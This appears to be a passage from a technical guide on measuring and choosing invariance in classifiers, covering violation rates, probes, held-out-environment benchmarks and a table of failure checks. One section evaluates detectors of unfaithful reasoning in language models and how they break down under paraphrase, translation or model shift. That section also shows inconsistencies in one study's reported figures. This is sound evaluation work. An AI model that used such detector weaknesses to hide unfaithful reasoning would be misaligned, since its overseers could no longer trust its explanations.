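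The shift used to choose the amount of invariance should also be about as large as the shift expected in use. In the anchor regression example with laboratory machines, an engineer who compared the four values of γ on a machine with an offset of 1 would choose γ = 1. On a machine with an offset of 3, that choice has a clearly higher error than γ = 9.

The kernel example shows what the resulting plot might look like. Take the confusable pair, for which the invariant kernel gives images of different classes a similarity of 0.6. Instead of learning the weights, fix the invariant kernel's share and assume the same standard deviation of 0.2. The accuracies in per cent are:

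| Share of the invariant kernel | Upright images | Rotated images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 59.9 |
| 0.25 | 100.0 | 73.4 |
| 0.5 | 100.0 | 84.1 |
| 0.75 | 99.6 | 91.5 |
| 1 | 97.7 | 96.0 |

MKL trained on upright images would again choose a share of 0. A share of 0.5 barely lowers accuracy on upright images and removes more than half of the errors on rotated ones. Among the five shares, 0.75 gives the highest overall accuracy if between about 4% and 30% of the images in use are rotated, and 1 gives the highest if more are rotated. An engineer who wants the highest worst-case accuracy would choose 1. The plot shows how much accuracy is lost with each choice, but the engineer still has to estimate how often rotated images will occur.

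An engineer with only one environment can test invariance by transforming labelled images in ways known to preserve the label. Bouchacourt and colleagues tested two ImageNet networks on validation photographs enlarged by random amounts, up to 36 times in area. One network had trained without augmentation, the other on crops that enlarged objects up to about 12.5 times. The second network did better, but its accuracy began to fall at the smallest enlargements, far inside the range it had trained on. The accuracy curve alone does not show whether training over a range of sizes had produced only partial invariance or the enlarged photographs had lost useful content at their edges.

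### Measuring invariance directly

The most direct measure for a finished classifier is how often its prediction changes when a transformation leaves the correct label the same. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, call this the invariance-violation rate. They combine it with alteration sensitivity, which is how often the prediction changes correctly when the transformation changes the label. Both are necessary because a classifier that always gives the same answer never violates invariance but has a sensitivity of zero.

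High accuracy does not guarantee a low violation rate. Suppose a transformation moves the classifier's score by a fixed amount b, upwards or downwards with equal probability. The prediction changes if the score was within b of the decision threshold and moved towards it. The violation rate is then

½ · P(|m| ≤ b),

where m is the distance between the score and the threshold. If m is normally distributed around zero and b is half its standard deviation, 19% of the predictions change. If b equals the standard deviation, 34% change. Two equally accurate classifiers can have very different numbers of scores near the threshold, so the engineer has to measure the violation rate separately.

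For a representation, Bouchacourt and colleagues use

invariance = (b − d) / b.

Here d is the distance between the representations of an image and its transformed copy, and b is now the distance between the representations of an image and a transformed copy of another, randomly chosen image. If d is 0.1 and b is 0.5, the invariance is 0.8. A value of 1 means that the transformation does not change the representation. Without dividing by b, a representation that places all images close together would seem invariant to everything. The score is computed for ten magnitudes of each transformation, which shows how far an invariance extends.

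A low invariance score can mean that the representation is equivariant. One way to check is to subtract the transformed image's representation from the original's and compare the differences across images. If a shift moves every representation in about the same direction, the representation records the shift in a predictable way. An untrained convolutional network was equivariant to shifts by this test, though it was not invariant to them.

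A third measure is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the transformation or the environment from the representation. If a linear probe can identify the hospital, a linear classifier trained for another task could also use that information. Even if the linear probe does no better than chance, a more flexible one might succeed.

The engineer should include images from the expected new conditions when testing with any of these measures, because the vision models tested with the Lie derivative were less equivariant on images from a different distribution.

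### Identical predictions, different invariance

Measurements of predictions and representations can disagree. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, shows this with a simple construction. Let h be the representation and c the classifier, so that the prediction for an input x is c(h(x)). Append any further number q(x) to the representation, and let the new classifier ignore it:

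h′(x) = (h(x), q(x)), c′(u, v) = c(u).

The predictions, accuracy and loss stay the same on any dataset. But if q(x) is the angle of the image, a rotation-invariant representation becomes sensitive to rotation.

Sevetlidis calls the set of all representation and classifier pairs that give the same predictions a fiber. By his criterion, predictions determine a property of the representation only if every pair in the fiber shares that property. Invariance fails this test when the engineer allows any representation and any classifier. It passes if the classifier must give different outputs for different representations. A classifier that returns only a class label usually doesn't meet this condition, because many representations lead to the same label.

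If the representation is invariant, the predictions must be too, so a prediction that changes under rotation proves that the representation is not invariant to rotation. The representation may still vary with rotation even when the predictions stay the same.

Sevetlidis applied the construction to several image collections. On Office-Home, appending the name of the source raised a probe's accuracy at identifying the source from 66.7% to 100%. On CIFAR-10, appending information about the transformation raised a probe's accuracy at recognising it from 59.5% to 79.1%. Neither addition changed any predictions. These results follow from the construction, so they show only that common measures respond to it, not how often trained networks store information that their classifiers ignore.

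The appended number is harmless under any shift as long as the classifier stays fixed, because the classifier ignores it for every input. But a new classifier trained on the same representation may use it. For example, it could learn to use a hospital code as a shortcut for predicting a disease that is common in one hospital. An engineer who deploys a fixed system should therefore test its predictions, and one who publishes an encoder for others should also test the representation.

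A second experiment used networks with similar accuracy instead of identical predictions. Sevetlidis trained networks on Waterbirds in five ways, with ten seeds each, then chose, for each method, the settings whose validation accuracy and loss were closest to those of ordinary training. The "background" column shows how accurately a probe could tell from the representation whether the background was land or water. The last column shows how far transformations moved the representation, so lower values mean more invariance.

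| Training | Accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) | Background (%) | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7 | 59.0 | 88.7 | 0.387 |
| Narrow representation | 88.3 | 55.2 | 82.1 | 0.278 |
| Penalty on information about the input | 88.8 | 54.5 | 85.5 | 0.444 |
| Penalty on changes under augmentation | 89.0 | 63.1 | 89.3 | 0.326 |
| Contrastive, using the labels | 88.8 | 60.0 | 89.3 | 0.361 |

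Although the accuracies are within about one point of each other, the narrow representation contained less accessible information about the background and changed less under transformations. The penalty on information reduced the accessible background information but did not make the representation more stable under transformations.

Neither measure reliably predicted worst-group accuracy. The two networks with the least accessible background information had the lowest worst-group accuracy. These accuracies varied by 8 to 12 points between seeds, though, so even the four-point advantage of the augmentation penalty over ordinary training may be due to chance. Measuring invariance can help explain a failure, but it cannot replace testing accuracy under the shift.

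### Benchmarks with held-out environments

How researchers choose settings can decide whether a specialised method appears to work. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a collection of datasets that each contain several environments, with one held out for testing. They tuned empirical risk minimisation (ERM) as carefully as the methods designed for new environments, and it matched them. They also argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings without access to the test environment.

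Many of these methods, including invariant risk minimisation, become ordinary training (ERM) when the weight of their invariance term is zero. A tie with ERM therefore suggests that tuning seldom found a weight that clearly helped on those datasets. Invariance can still help, since IRMv1 was far more accurate than ERM on the coloured digits.

WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2021, focuses on shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals and new wildlife camera locations. Models trained with ERM lost considerable accuracy in the new environments, and the specialised methods of the time did not close the gap. So the tie on DomainBed does not mean ERM handles such shifts well.

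Both benchmarks predate current encoders such as DINOv3, which may change the ranking of methods. The test is still needed with a large pretrained encoder, since ordinary training on frozen CLIP features failed on the coloured digits.

### Retraining noise in detectors of unfaithful reasoning

In a test under shift, random variation between training runs can also look like an effect of the shift. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues studied this problem in detectors that judge whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that the model's answer actually results from the steps it wrote down. A detector should give the same verdict after the reasoning is paraphrased or translated, provided the change does not affect its faithfulness.

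The researchers used 750 questions to produce 14,996 pieces of reasoning under various conditions. They compared five existing kinds of detector with their own, SIFT (unrelated to the image descriptor of that name). They trained SIFT on a model's internal activations with both the IRM penalty and a domain-adversarial penalty. It can also abstain.

To estimate the effect of chance, they trained each detector four times with different starting weights and data orders. They subtracted the rate at which these runs disagreed on unaltered reasoning from the violation rate, and attributed the remainder to the shift. They conclude that over 80% of the instability is noise from retraining the detector. They call this sampling noise, but it doesn't come from the language model giving different answers. In the table, AUROC again measures how well a detector ranks examples, and the third column gives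 its lowest value across new subjects, new models and a new language.

| What the detector uses | AUROC, familiar data | AUROC, worst shift | Violation rate | Share due to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of planted hints | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.310 | 30% |
| Responses to edited reasoning | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.280 | 30% |
| Internal activations | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.250 | 30% |
| Behaviour and activations | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.270 | 30% |
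| Stability of attention | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.282 | 82% |
| SIFT | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.102 | 27% |

The claim that retraining accounts for more than 80% of the instability fits only the attention detector. For the other five, the same calculation attributes 70% or more of the instability to the shift. Averaged over all six violation rates, retraining accounts for about 40%. Retraining's share is exactly 30% for four of the detectors, which would be a surprising coincidence if the researchers measured each one separately.

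The subtraction is also questionable. The violation rate compares two verdicts from the same trained detector, so differences between training runs may not contribute to it. Suppose the detector from one run labels 60% of the examples faithful, the detector from another labels 80% faithful, and paraphrasing never changes either detector's verdicts. The detectors disagree on at least 20% of the examples, but both have a violation rate of zero.

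Retraining noise is also too small to explain the drops in AUROC. The standard deviation of AUROC across seeds was between 0.006 and 0.025, while the worst shift lowered AUROC by 0.10 to 0.29. The study reports a smaller drop of 0.16 for the attention detector, apparently because that figure is the average over the three shifts, while the figures for the other detectors are for the worst shift.

The study's comparison of SIFT with the other detectors is also unreliable. Each detector's overall score is a number no larger than 1 multiplied by the share of examples on which it gives a verdict. SIFT gave a verdict on 49% of examples, so its score could be at most 0.49, but the study reports 0.72. The study also reports SIFT results for Claude 3 and GPT-4o, whose internal activations are not public.

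The results therefore don't support treating shift as a minor problem. Training with several seeds is still good practice, because it shows how large a difference must be before an engineer should attribute it to an invariance. Mohammad and colleagues also recommend averaging the predictions of three or four runs, which reduces the noise without any invariance term.

### Recognising a failed choice

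The table lists failures that can result from choosing invariance poorly or testing that choice poorly. Several visible signs of these failures have more than one possible cause, so each row includes a check.

| Failure | Visible sign | Check that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The training data lack a variation | Accuracy is high at first and falls as the shift grows | Transform labelled held-out images and plot accuracy against the size of the change; add such images to training and see whether accuracy recovers |
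| The invariance makes two classes identical | The same two classes remain confused however many examples the engineer adds | Retrain without that invariance and compare the errors on those classes |
| The penalty determines the learned range | The range shrinks to zero or grows to its cut-off | Retrain with several values of λ and compare the ranges |
| Matching features has merged or swapped classes | The discriminator does no better than chance, but predicted class frequencies look implausible | Measure accuracy for each class on a small labelled sample from the new domain |
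| The classifier relies on an unstable cue | Accuracy is much lower in one environment or group | Change only the suspected cue, such as the background, and count how many predictions change |
| A frozen encoder has discarded needed information | More labels and a more flexible classifier do not help | Train probes on earlier layers and on a different encoder |
| Predictions are invariant but the representation is not | A new classifier on the same encoder fails under a shift that the old one handled | Measure how far the transformation moves the representation, and train a probe to recognise it |
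| The engineer chose settings on the test environment | The advantage disappears in another environment | Apply the same selection rule again, with an environment that played no part in any choice |
| Retraining noise looks like an effect of invariance | The ranking of methods changes from run to run | Train each method with several seeds and compare the difference with the spread |
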